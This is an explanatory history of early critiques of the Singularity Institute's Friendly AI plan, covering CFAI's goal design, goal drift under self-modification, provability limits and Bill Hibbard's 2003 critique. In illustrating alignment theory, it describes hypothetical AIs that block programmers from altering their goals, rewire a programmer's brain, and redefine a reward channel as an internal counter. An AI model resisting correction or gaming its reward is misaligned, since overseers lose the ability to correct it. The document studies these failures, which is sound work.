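# Early outside critiques of the Singularity Institute's Friendly AI program, 2001 to 2008

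## What the Singularity Institute proposed in 2001

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) used the term "Friendly AI" for an artificial intelligence whose goals are benevolent toward humans and stay that way as the system improves itself. SIAI was a small American nonprofit that began work in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI), by SIAI research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), was one of the first detailed published plans for building such a system. The institute also issued the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI, a short set of design recommendations based on CFAI. Between 2001 and 2008, a handful of outsiders, most of them AI researchers, disputed the plan in essays, on blogs and on mailing lists, and Yudkowsky answered many of them directly. They doubted that a benevolent goal would last once an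 AI could rewrite itself, and they found key terms undefined and the politics naive. One of them, Bill Hibbard, proposed basing an AI's values on human happiness instead.

### The institute and its document

The Singularity Institute (SIAI) wanted to bring about superhuman AI, and its safety work was part of that project. Declan McCullagh's Wired profile, *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001), described Yudkowsky as a 21-year-old who had opted out of high school and college because he thought the danger from unfriendly AI was too near to leave time for them. Yudkowsky expected a "Singularity", a point at which progress speeds up so sharply that nobody can usefully predict what follows. He told McCullagh that the institute was in the business of "creating it and reacting to it" as well as predicting it. The institute had little money, and in 2004 it was still looking for donors, through its supporter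 bulletin *The SIAI Voice* (2004), to match $10,000 toward a subsistence salary for him.

A draft for open comment came out on 18 April 2001. Yudkowsky (2001) explained in the announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, that a planned "small subpaper" had taken eight months and grown to twice the length of the rest of the larger work it belonged to. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June, with two endorsements printed at the front. Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind and later one of the plan's most persistent critics, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, credited the institute with starting to fill one of the largest blanks in the picture of humanity's future.

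### Friendliness at the top

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that an AI's safety must come from its goals. A design may not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a safeguard fails once the AI becomes clever enough. He also considers it prudent to assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force.

CFAI defines a supergoal as a goal a system pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal as one it pursues only because it expects that to serve a supergoal. A subgoal gets its desirability from the outcome it is expected to lead to. If an outcome has a desirability of 14.81, and an event has an 83% chance of leading to it, the event has a desirability of 12.29. The event loses that desirability if the prediction fails or the outcome stops being desirable.

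Friendliness is the only supergoal in the design. Self-improvement is a subgoal, because a more capable AI, if it is Friendly, will do people more good. Self-preservation is also a subgoal, so the AI has reason to keep itself running only as far as that serves Friendliness. Yudkowsky stresses that a course of action that does not lead to Friendliness has no desirability to begin with, so Friendliness does not need to overrule other goals. He therefore warns programmers against making a useful subgoal a supergoal, even when they badly want the AI to concentrate on it. If they want the AI to work on improving itself, they should ask why they want that and give the AI that reason.

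CFAI devotes little space to what the AI should do for people. Yudkowsky's working assumption was "volition-based Friendliness", under which the AI would avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, try to prevent them, and try to fulfil people's requests. He expected programmers to get some of this wrong, and most of CFAI is about how an AI could recover from their mistakes.

### A goal the system can doubt

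In one of his examples, a programmer tells a young AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI takes this to mean it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer protests and offers to revise the goal.

If the AI holds the goal as correct by definition, the protest is useless, because a revised AI would make fewer copies, which is a loss by the only standard the system has. The same reasoning applies to any fixed goals. For example, an AI with three supergoals would block its programmers from deleting the third, because its future self would otherwise pursue only two of them, a worse outcome by its current goals.

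Adding a higher goal, such as satisfying the programmer about the content of the goal system, only means that the AI treats the higher goal as fixed instead. In Yudkowsky's second version of the dialogue, the AI accepts this goal and offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

His own remedy is called "external reference semantics". The AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, and it treats what the programmers type as evidence about that thing. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives an action a 90% chance of being Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is Friendly in 90,000, and the AI expects the programmers to object by mistake in only 9 of those. The action is unFriendly in the other 10,000, and it expects them to object in 9,000. An objection leaves 9,009 worlds, and the action is unFriendly in 9,000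 of them, so the AI raises its estimate that the action is unFriendly from 10% to 99.9%. This is why such an AI would accept a correction without a separate rule telling it to obey.

An AI that accepts correction can still do damage before it is corrected. In the third dialogue, the AI agrees to revise its goal but has already transformed the Midwest. In the fourth, after more training, it remembers having been wrong about goals before, judges that a few seconds' delay matters little compared with an accidental catastrophe, and asks first. Yudkowsky gives this reasoning in prose, but it can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the AI's confidence in its reading of the instruction, *c* the loss from stopping to ask, and *D* the damage if the reading is wrong. The AI should ask when *c* < (1 − *p*)*D*. At 90% confidence, it should ask whenever the possible damage is more than ten times the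 loss from the delay. A system with a fixed goal has *p* = 1, so the right-hand side is zero and it never asks.

The formula also shows a weakness in the scheme. An AI that is wrong and nearly certain behaves much like one with a fixed goal, so the scheme depends on the AI's doubt being real and about the right size. Yudkowsky recognized part of this problem. He warned that the numbers attached to supergoals might be mere weights that certain signals raise and lower, and that calling such a weight a probability "doesn't make it one". In that case, he argued, the AI would end up pursuing the signals.

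### Judging where the goals came from

This arrangement is circular because the AI trusts the programmers' statements about Friendliness on the programmers' own word that those statements are reliable. Yudkowsky thinks the circularity is harmless as long as the statements are true, but it limits how much the AI can trust them. If the AI reads about human nature and concludes that there is at least a 0.2% chance that its makers are badly self-deceived, no statement of theirs can make it more than 99.8% confident. Catching them in a deliberate lie about something basic would cast doubt on nearly everything they taught it.

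His answer is "causal validity semantics". The AI sees itself as the end of a causal chain that runs from human evolution through the programmers' upbringing and philosophies to their intentions, their keystrokes, its code and its actions. It then tries to work out which links carried the intended pattern and which interfered with it. In the simplest case, a programmer who means to type "You have been Friendly" types "Fierndly" and corrects it. From this the AI can learn that there was an intention behind the keystrokes and that something interfered with it. A bug in the code also counts as interference, as does a bad design whose results its author would disown and, in principle, a mistake in the programmers' philosophy. The AI should rewrite itself as its programmers should have written it, and if they come to regret giving it causal validity semantics, it should be able to accept that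 too.

Yudkowsky separates good causes from bad ones with the rule that an effect cannot have greater validity than its cause. He admits that tracing validity back this way has no stopping point. There were no valid causes before there were minds on Earth, so at some point an invalid cause must have had a valid effect. His solution, "renormalization", has the AI judge each of its principles by all the others together, with a prejudice against any principle that justifies only itself. He describes himself as "slightly shaky" on part of this and calls the conclusion very tentative. His uncertainty matters for what came later, because the AI's judgement of its principles can only be as good as the principles it starts with.

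### The definition of Friendliness

In section 3.4.4 of CFAI, Yudkowsky tries to base those principles on more than the tastes of a few programmers. (Critics cite the 2001 numbering; in MIRI's later PDF the section is 5.6.3.) He divides a human mind into three layers. The "panhuman" layer holds the complex adaptations that at least 99% of people share. The "gaussian" layer holds quantities that vary along a bell curve, such as levels of ability or the strength of an emotion. The "personality" layer holds beliefs, ideas and everything else a person has picked up. He proposes that a finished Friendly AI should ground its principles in the first two layers and leave out the programmers' personalities.

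Yudkowsky proposes superimposing the preferences of all humanity. He argues that selfish preferences point in a different direction for each person and so don't reinforce one another, while altruism, especially the kind that treats everyone alike, points the same way in everybody and adds up. He compares the difference to that between ordinary light and a laser. If 95% of people think an even split of the solar system is fair and the other 5% each think it fairer to have it all to themselves, the 5% have no common claim to set against the majority. He calls what remains "programmer-independent normative altruism", where "normative" means what people would hold if their reasoning were in good order.

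The argument works for greed but less well for vengefulness, which is also a common human adaptation. Vengefulness need not cancel out, because many people may want the same offender punished. To exclude it, the AI must already have some idea of which common traits are good, and the definition relies on the word "normative" to supply that idea. Yudkowsky soon replaced this definition with the one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), under which the AI would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

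### Fast takeoff and no regulation

Yudkowsky included much of this machinery because he did not expect people to have many years to watch and repair the AI. He expected a "seed AI", a system built to improve its own design repeatedly, to undergo a "hard takeoff", rising from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence in weeks or hours. Several critics preferred the alternative, a "soft takeoff" lasting years or decades. He thought a hard takeoff was both the most likely case and the safest to plan for, much as a bridge engineer plans for far more traffic than an accountant does. On this assumption, the first such AI could gain nearly absolute physical power, and its builders would have to reach that point without making any irreversible errors.

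In section 4.2.1 (6.2.1 in the PDF), Yudkowsky wrote that he expected any regulations Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". He thought lawmakers would favour rules that sounded absolute, such as unbreakable prohibitions in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and would see an AI's ability to question its goals as a loophole. He also thought courts would be unable to check compliance. He compared such regulation to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, under which someone who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the theory, and he relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right.

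Another part of CFAI weakens that last point. Yudkowsky expected growing computing power to lower the skill needed to build an AI without changing the difficulty of Friendliness. He wrote that any good hacker with enough hardware might build one, and that if money mattered more than talent, safety would depend on how widely the AI community had accepted a workable theory.

### The Guidelines and the first critics

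Academic researchers showed little interest. One well-known researcher, whom McCullagh did not name, answered his request for comment with "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought making an AI friendly would be easy compared with making one reasonably intelligent. The demand for code had some merit, since CFAI contained dialogues, flowcharts and invented probabilities, and Yudkowsky conceded to McCullagh that there was no code yet.

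The serious argument took place on SL4, a mailing list where people who already took superhuman AI seriously discussed how to build it and what the public would make of it. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted the most systematic attack there. In it Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, cited the Guidelines by number. The four recommendations he singled out all concern how an AI learns its own supergoal:

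- Recommendation 3 covers changes to the content of the supergoal.
- Recommendation 4 depends on what counts as "valid" and "good".
- Recommendation 5 asks for causal validity semantics: the AI should model the process that led to its creation, including the programmers' intentions.
- Recommendation 7 deals with what is "mistaken".

Hibbard's proposal drew on two standard methods of machine learning. In supervised learning, people label examples, such as photographs of happy and unhappy faces, and the system learns to classify new ones. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a reward for some, and learns which behavior earns the most reward over time. CFAI instead centers on explicit reasoning about probabilities, which Hibbard thought was an inadequate model of intelligence.

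Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether anyone could define Friendliness or prove that a system had it. Goertzel had been arguing with Yudkowsky since before CFAI appeared. In *Re: "friendly AI" research*, written in October 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) reported that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that grew smarter slowly and still worked within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change Goertzel's mind, or at least to get him to agree that it made sense to overdesign for an AI that improved quickly. Goertzel later objected to the supergoal itself and questioned whether it would remain after the AI had rewritten itself many times.

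## Would a Friendly goal survive self-modification? Objections from 2002 to 2006

Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to stay Friendly because it would judge any change to itself by its current goal and reject changes it expected to make it less Friendly. Goertzel understood the argument but doubted that it would hold over a long series of changes. Other researchers later raised objections, most of them to the idea that anyone could prove the goal would last.

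### Small errors and drift

In March 2002, Goertzel was writing a book about Novamente, the AI system he was building, and Yudkowsky had asked how its goals worked. Novamente was a network of nodes and links with no built-in ranking of goals. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) explained that its designers could still come close to Yudkowsky's scheme by keeping one node, MaximizeFriendliness, constantly active and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as subgoals of that one.

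Goertzel then described how the goal might decay. While modifying itself to stay Friendly, the AI might make a small error that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, and it would use that poorer judgement to assess the next modification. He thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point, and that the AI's idea of Friendliness might also drift without any definite error. Giving the AI a further goal of never changing the concept would not help much, because a concept in Novamente gets its meaning from its relations to all the others. The Friendliness node could look the same while changes in the network around it changed its meaning.

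If each modification has a chance *r* of damaging the goal without the AI noticing, the chance that the goal is still intact after *n* modifications is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is 0.1%, that comes to 37% after 1,000 modifications and less than 1% after 5,000. But if *r* starts at 0.1% and halves each time, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%. Goertzel took Yudkowsky to be assuming that the AI would become careful quickly enough for the goal to last, and wrote that his own intuition was "not so clear".

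CFAI offered some protection, since its AI could correct a mistaken description of Friendliness as long as it still recognized the evidence against it. Goertzel's example is harder to deal with because the damage is to the AI's judgement of that evidence. He suggested keeping the AI in constant contact with Friendly people, since minds that often deal with one another tend to keep the same concepts. He did not claim this would be enough, and it would presumably work less well once the AI thought much faster than the people around it.

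Yudkowsky later treated value drift as a danger for an AI built without enough understanding. *What I Think, If Not Why*, one of his posts, describes the default outcome as an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and whose values may change along the way, until it is clever enough to guarantee its later improvements. It then freezes whatever values it has.

### A mind or a weather system

The argument resumed on SL4 in May 2002 under the heading "supergoal stability". Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather. Informal arguments about the stability of weather systems had been popular until the 1970s, when Edward Lorenz's older work on chaos became well known. Goertzel thought that he and Yudkowsky were both making the same kind of informal argument, and that real study of goal stability would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

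Yudkowsky replied that weather was the wrong comparison because a mind improving itself makes choices. He argued that people who saw self-modification only as random drift would miss the forces that made it more than that, and so could not build a Friendly AI.

This is a fair answer to the analogy. A ship can reach port through bad weather if someone keeps correcting its course, but only while the compass is accurate. Goertzel was worried that whatever guided the AI's corrections might not stay accurate. Yudkowsky also warned in the same message that builders could not just expect the AI to be intelligent in this sense, because they had to create that intelligence themselves. His description of a successful Friendly AI is not evidence that anyone could build one.

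### Abstract values at the top

Goertzel made a different objection that same month in *Thoughts on AI Morality* (Goertzel 2002). He asked which moral systems were likely to survive among self-modifying AIs, and how people could build an AI that would act on a system they liked. He distinguished basic values from those derived from them. Nearly all humans value human life, for example, but they derive very different rules from it about abortion and capital punishment. A value that is basic for one species may be derived for another. An AI whose basic value was life in general might treat "value human life" as a specific rule, much as people treat rules about cows.

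He combined this with his theory of the "dual network", which he had developed in several books during the 1990s. The theory holds that a mind arranges its concepts both in a hierarchy and in a web of mutual influence. More abstract concepts sit higher in the hierarchy, and the part of the mind that deals with an abstract concept tends to control the parts that deal with the concepts it covers.

Goertzel thought SIAI's design reversed this order. It put a concrete value, being good to humans, at the top, above more general ones such as creating new ideas. He believed that the dual network was an "attractor", a form that complex systems tend towards, so self-modification would soon push the AI's values into that form and overturn the ones its makers had imposed. He also thought that a special concern for humans would be unnatural to an AI very unlike a human.

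Goertzel's alternative was to build in the most abstract values and teach the rest. The "Easy" values included creating new patterns, keeping a diverse set of them and preserving old ones that had proved useful. A program can measure these values mathematically from the start. His team wired Novamente's PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the brain's pleasure signals, so that its satisfaction rose when the system met the Easy values.

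The "Hard" values concerned life and happiness, including human happiness. A young AI has no concept of either, so its makers have nothing to connect to the PleasureNode. Once it forms these concepts, they are spread across much of a complicated mind. Goertzel expected that tinkering with them would distort them, or that later self-modifications would undo the work. He preferred to have human teachers trigger the PleasureNode directly when the system was around living things and happy people. This was not yet possible with Novamente, which lacked the vision and hearing to recognize them.

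The essay also reported that when Goertzel's team ran early prototypes, they had found that the systems needed a built-in goal of keeping themselves healthy, contrary to CFAI's treatment of self-preservation as a subgoal. The prototypes had to avoid using up all the memory from the start, before they could infer from the good of other beings that doing so was bad. But these systems were very simple, and Goertzel thought a more mature one might not need the built-in goal.

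Goertzel expected the Easy values to be the most durable, the Hard values less so, and narrow rules such as "be good to humans" the least. If he was right, the AI would be most likely to keep the values that protect people least, since it could create an enormous variety of patterns in a world without humans. He saw some of this danger, warning that an AI might become superhumanly intelligent without ever learning to tell whether a human was happy, and he gave the Hard values only "a prayer of survival".

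### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, replied on 6 May that Goertzel had confused two kinds of structure. Categories form a hierarchy because some are kinds of others, while goals form one because some events lead to others. A parent might learn a trade, earn money and move to another country, all for the sake of one particular child. The child is much more concrete than money or employment, but is still at the top of the parent's goals.

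He added that people's goals tend to involve "basic-level" categories, the most general ones that a person can still picture and handle in a single way, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". Much of what people mean by Friendliness is at this level for them, and an AI might come to see it the same way. He thought even a highly abstract goal could be kept stable if it was firmly linked to more concrete concepts and the AI kept receiving feedback about it, perhaps from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

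The distinction between events and categories removes the main support for Goertzel's charge. Even if abstract concepts control concrete ones in a mind, it does not follow that an abstract goal must control a concrete one. But Yudkowsky's reply does not address the March argument about accumulating errors. A yes/no button also helps only while the AI still cares what the programmer's answer means.

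Goertzel himself called the dual network "merely an hypothesis" and wrote that nobody had a framework for estimating the probability that Friendliness would be lost. He thought the probability was extremely high, while Yudkowsky apparently thought it was fairly low. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) later recalled in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that by 2006 Goertzel was describing a Friendly AI in terms of joy, growth and freedom, which are broad values of the kind he had recommended in 2002.

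### Loosemore and complex systems

Richard Loosemore, who wrote on SL4 as a cognitive scientist, rejected the idea that a goal hierarchy should drive the AI. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) assumed that an AI would need a motivational system underneath its intelligence to determine what gave it pleasure, with curiosity as the default. That October he proposed keeping this system separate from the AI's list of immediate goals. Researchers could put different motivational systems into small AIs, let them interact in simple virtual worlds, and watch which ones stayed stable and cooperative.

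Loosemore's more general objection came from the study of complex systems, in which many simple parts interact and adapt. Such systems often show regular patterns that nobody can derive from the rules for the parts. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006) uses the example of Conway's Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. The rules produce moving shapes called gliders and "guns" that fire them, but Loosemore believed that no set of equations would ever generate all the regular forms from the rules. He expected a working AI to be such a system. Its designers might give the parts neat rules for reasoning about probability and still not get a mind that reasoned that way as a whole. In that case, he argued, an absolute guarantee of Friendliness was impossible, although weaker indications might be available.

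Yudkowsky offered to take any three subtleties of real intelligence and describe how an ideal probabilistic reasoner with infinite computing power would produce them. Loosemore answered that the followers of Ptolemy could have said the same about planetary motion, given an infinite number of epicycles, and they were still wrong about the mechanism. This was a good reply, because describing a behavior in a formalism does not show how to build a machine that has it. Loosemore did not claim to have proved his own case, and he allowed that an AI built on probabilistic reasoning might turn out not to be complex in his sense.

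Life also provides a counterexample to the stronger reading of his argument. Enthusiasts have built patterns in it that work as logic gates, and they can predict exactly what those patterns will do, although they cannot do this for an arbitrary starting grid. Michael Wilson, another SL4 contributor, made a similar argument about AI in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (2005). He expected AIs suited to formal proof to resemble ordinary software more than living things. He thought Loosemore's experiments with motivation were far too dangerous, since finding a stable Friendly system by trial and error would "probably get everyone killed". When Loosemore replied that SIAI had only "armchair speculation", Wilson admitted that he had no workable theory of Friendly AI himself, but said he could see the institute making steady progress towards one.

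The objection still largely holds for whatever an AI learns after it starts running. Unlike the designer of a logic gate in Conway's Game of Life, who chooses every cell, an AI's designer does not choose every concept the AI will form.

### The plan for a proof

By 2004, Yudkowsky wanted more than an AI with a good motive for keeping its goal. In a conversation that another SL4 member posted that May, Yudkowsky proposed starting from an "invariant", a precisely stated property that remains true through every change. The AI would obey the invariant as a matter of logical deduction, and the invariant would include a requirement that the AI build only successors that provably obeyed the invariant too.

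The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. Programmers prove that the first version has the property and that any version with the property creates only successors that have it. Every later version then has it, however many there are. This would directly answer Goertzel's objection about accumulating errors, because each step would carry no risk apart from faults in the hardware or in the assumptions. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, planned to deal with hardware faults by calculating failure rates and ensuring that a single flipped bit could not destroy the system.

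He divided the work into four problems:

- Specify a class of invariants that a self-improving system can provably stay within.
- Given one of them, design a system that proves it follows that invariant.
- Find a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant.
- Intend something good.

The proof would cover only what happens inside the machine, since nobody can prove how the outside world will respond. The proof could also hold for the wrong goal. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has the invariant "maximize the reward channel", by which its makers mean a green button they press when they are pleased. The AI might redefine the channel as an internal counter and increase that instead, and still satisfy the theorem. He therefore also wanted the AI to check the invariant against its programmers' intentions, but he hoped for only about 90% confidence in that check and wrote that he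 was still working out how to do it.

### Gödel, Penrose and Legg

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called the planned proof an interesting idea but complained that SIAI had published no details. He objected that any such proof must be carried out in a formal system, a set of axioms and rules of inference. Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that a machine based on a consistent system must therefore be less capable than a human. By this reasoning, an AI simple enough for SIAI's proof to cover would be too limited to be superhuman.

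Gödel's theorem shows that some truths are unprovable in the system, but the safety of a particular AI need not be one of them. Yudkowsky had already allowed for a proof that depended on an unproved assumption, such as the consistency of ordinary arithmetic. Penrose's extension of the argument is much weaker, and most logicians reject it. A human must assume that the system is consistent to see that the unprovable statement is true, and a machine can draw the same conclusion from the same assumption.

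In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, then a doctoral student, gave a more exact result about the limits of proof. He considered programs that learn to predict sequences of bits. Running any such predictor and always outputting the opposite of its forecast produces a sequence that it cannot learn. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must itself contain about *n* bits of information, even when compressed.

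Suppose someone could prove, for a very large *n*, that a certain predictor had this power. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of that kind, and print the predictor it concerned. The program would need to contain only the rules of the formal system and the number *n*, which takes roughly log *n* bits to write down. It would therefore be a much shorter description of the predictor than the first result allows. So beyond some level of power, predictors exist that nobody can prove to be that powerful.

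On his blog that year, Legg also sketched a proof that provably Friendly AI was impossible, but the sketch turned out to be unsound. His theorem about predictors does not prove the claim either. The theorem is an obstacle to proving that an AI is both powerful and Friendly, because such a proof would have to establish the AI's power. But SIAI needed to prove only that an AI would keep its goal, however powerful it turned out to be, and the theorem does not prevent that.

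### Proofs for a program built to be proved

A more general obstacle comes from the theory of computation. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, and in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to other properties of what programs do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research center in Cambridge, explains that the same reasoning applies to safety, so a checker that had to classify every possible program as safe or unsafe would fail on some of them.

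A designer does not have to handle every possible program. It is easy to prove that a loop counting down from ten will stop, because its author wrote it to stop. The designers of a self-modifying AI can likewise have it adopt a change only when it has a proof that the change preserves its goal, and otherwise keep its current code. Because of Rice's theorem, the AI will reject some harmless changes, perhaps including very useful ones, but it never has to decide the hard cases.

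The need for proof may still be too great a constraint in practice. In his 2009 post *Funding safe AGI*, Legg no longer relied on the claim that a proof was impossible. He argued that betting everything on one design constrained by the need for proof "spells almost certain failure", and preferred to fund several promising teams.

Goertzel, who had once rated the loss of Friendliness as extremely likely, later moved partway towards Yudkowsky's position. *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (Goertzel 2010) describes an AI in which a few parts stay fixed. A separate evaluator scores possible futures against the goal, another component predicts which programs would lead to which futures, and a fixed controller installs the program with the best expected score. The goal includes preserving this arrangement. Goertzel thought one could very likely prove that such an AI would keep its goal, assuming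 that the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He thought it would be harder to build an evaluator that could adapt the goal to a changing world without losing the goal's spirit. He did not expect the design to guarantee Friendliness, and in 2012 he and Joel Pitt still considered such a guarantee unachievable.

SIAI's successor, MIRI, later ran into a problem closer to the one Hibbard raised than his own argument would suggest. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an AI building a successor that would act on its own proofs. To approve the successor, the AI needs to know that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem prevents the AI from establishing this in general, because a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The AI can establish it for a successor that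 uses a weaker system, but then each generation has to be weaker than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found only partial solutions.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. The paper treats each modification as a computable step from one program to the next and proves that no algorithm can decide, for systems in general, whether a safety property will survive the next step. Verifying one fixed system at one moment remains possible. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system's safety can be certified to last only if its behavior has stopped changing. That conclusion is too strong for an AI that accepts only changes it can prove safe, since its behavior can change while the proved property still holds. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality,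 and nobody has yet shown how much capability an AI would lose by accepting them.

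## Bill Hibbard's 2003 critique: undefined terms, politics and regulation

Goertzel and Loosemore asked whether an AI would keep its goal, but Bill Hibbard was more concerned with who would choose it. He had set out his own ideas in a book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, before he posted a four-point critique of SIAI's plan to SL4 and another AI mailing list on 9 May 2003. Yudkowsky replied the next day, and Hibbard answered on 11 May.

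### Who chooses the values

Hibbard first argued that SIAI had ignored politics. He expected superhuman AI to change power relations throughout society, and people who already had wealth and power to try to steer it in their own favour. Individual researchers might make the breakthroughs, but wealthy organizations would buy their work or governments would seize it. The most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers", and their owners would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. Hibbard thought that only a strong public movement, leading to regulation and an agency to enforce it, could make these owners build AIs that served everyone. The regulation he had in mind resembled the laws on dangerous products and pollution.

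Yudkowsky replied that the danger came from accidents. Few people want to destroy the world, but someone with enough computing power might build an AI by brute force without understanding it, and the AI would not do what its makers thought they had told it. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it a set that fairly represented humanity. He found it hard to believe that someone who understood that much would use the knowledge for something "so small and mean".

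He also listed six assumptions that he saw behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them. Hibbard answered each one.

| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". An intelligent system works out the long-term effects of its behavior. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory of AI. | Algorithms matter too, but nobody will be able to keep the essential ones from powerful organizations. |
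| There is no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI. Everyone's technology improves at about the same rate. | He did not recognize this as his view. His book discusses how to train young AIs and how AIs may evolve. |
| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything. | He never said that building a safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can tell from a design whether an AI is safe. | Regulation will not be simple, but people expect governments to regulate nuclear energy, and without regulation AI will be unsafe. |
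| Officials can understand which design choices matter to society, and conflicts over those choices matter more than the builders' competence. | An AI that values profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one that values military victory may kill many people. |

Yudkowsky's argument is strong as long as nobody can control an AI's values, because a company that wants a profit-seeking AI and a charity that wants a kind one then face the same disaster. The argument is much weaker once somebody can control those values. The people who understand the technique may not have good intentions, or, as Hibbard had pointed out, they may work for an organization with other plans.

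### Undefined terms

Hibbard's second point was that the Guidelines gave no rigorous standards for "valid", "good", "mistaken" or "programmers' intentions", although an AI was supposed to use these terms to learn its supergoal. He worried that a company could exploit such loopholes by defining the terms to suit itself and building an AI that served only the company's interests.

Yudkowsky agreed, calling CFAI "confessedly incomplete." He wrote that a working theory would have to be stated entirely in terms of things that physically exist, the sensory information reaching the AI, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He agreed that it was alarming not to have such a theory yet, but he did not think better definitions would restrain anyone. He said he would be astonished if he could convey the method even to people who cooperated wholeheartedly, and he saw no chance of enforcing it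 on someone who opposed it.

This reply concedes that the terms were undefined, but the two men wanted definitions for different purposes. Hibbard wanted a standard that an inspector could hold a builder to, while Yudkowsky wanted a specification that a willing builder could work from.

Hibbard's third point concerned the AI's early learning. To apply CFAI's definition of Friendliness, an AI would have to know most humans well enough to sort their minds into layers and find the altruism they shared. Only a superintelligence could do that, so Hibbard asked what values would guide the AI before it became one. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. He thought a young AI should not act in the real world at all, but that if it had to, it should do what its programmer said, "maybe with its own humane veto".

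Hibbard also favoured limits on what young AIs could sense and do, but he pointed out that the AI proposed in CFAI would need access to large numbers of humans to learn what they had in common. An AI can learn about people from books and recordings without having any power over them, so these two requirements conflict less than they seem to. It would still need some value to determine how it used that knowledge, and CFAI did not supply one.

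### Intelligence and values

Finally, Hibbard thought CFAI relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities as evidence comes in) as a model of intelligence. In his view, intelligence begins with sensory experience and reinforcement learning, and reasoning develops because a learner has to solve the "credit assignment problem" of working out which of its earlier actions led to a later reward.

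Yudkowsky took this as a claim to have found a non-Bayesian form of reasoning, which he compared to a perpetual motion machine. He maintained that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard answered that he had never written "non-Bayesian", and that learning came before reasoning in the evolution of brains. These positions are compatible, because a theorist may be able to derive reinforcement learning from the mathematics of ideal decisions even if animals learned from rewards long before they could reason.

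Hibbard's main complaint was that SIAI had included parts of intelligence in its theory of safety. Under Recommendation 5, for example, the AI would model the process that created it, which Hibbard thought any sufficiently intelligent mind would do anyway. He thought designers should make an AI's reasoning accurate and otherwise leave it alone, and should control the AI through its basic values. However, SIAI also wanted the AI to correct its goals when the model showed that they differed from what its makers had intended. Intelligence alone would not ensure this, because a very intelligent AI could understand its makers' intentions perfectly and not care about them.

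Durant Schoon, another contributor to SL4, defended SIAI on 14 May. He argued that an AI that understood why it had its values could reconstruct them if something corrupted them, which would make it safer than one whose values a programmer had "carved in stone". Hibbard replied that this would not work "because values can only be derived from other values". The AI needs a standard to judge that a value is good, and SIAI had left its standards ambiguous. He thought that SIAI had done this because it feared getting them wrong, and that powerful people would exploit the ambiguity.

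Hibbard was right that an AI cannot learn what to value from facts alone, and David Hume had made much the same argument about human morality in the eighteenth century. But SIAI also planned to give its AI a basic value from the start. The AI's goal would be whatever its programmers' statements about Friendliness were evidence of. This is a reasonable way to build a system that can correct its mistakes, but Hibbard's inspector could not check a design against a goal that nobody had fully described.

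### How much time there would be

On 23 May, Goertzel suggested that the main disagreement was about the speed of takeoff. If AI arrived gradually, there would be time for the safeguards Hibbard was exploring, regulation and careful peer review. Much of what SIAI had written was more relevant to a hard takeoff. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff" and did not find that prospect very reassuring.

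Hibbard replied that the first intelligent machines could be decades away, because nobody was making real progress on the "grounding problem" of connecting a word such as "horse" to the sight, sound and smell of horses. He expected the singularity to follow years or even decades later, since a superhuman mind would still need a lot of experience to learn good judgement. He did not want regulation yet, and thought it would be "counter-productive" while AI research was still at the experimental stage.

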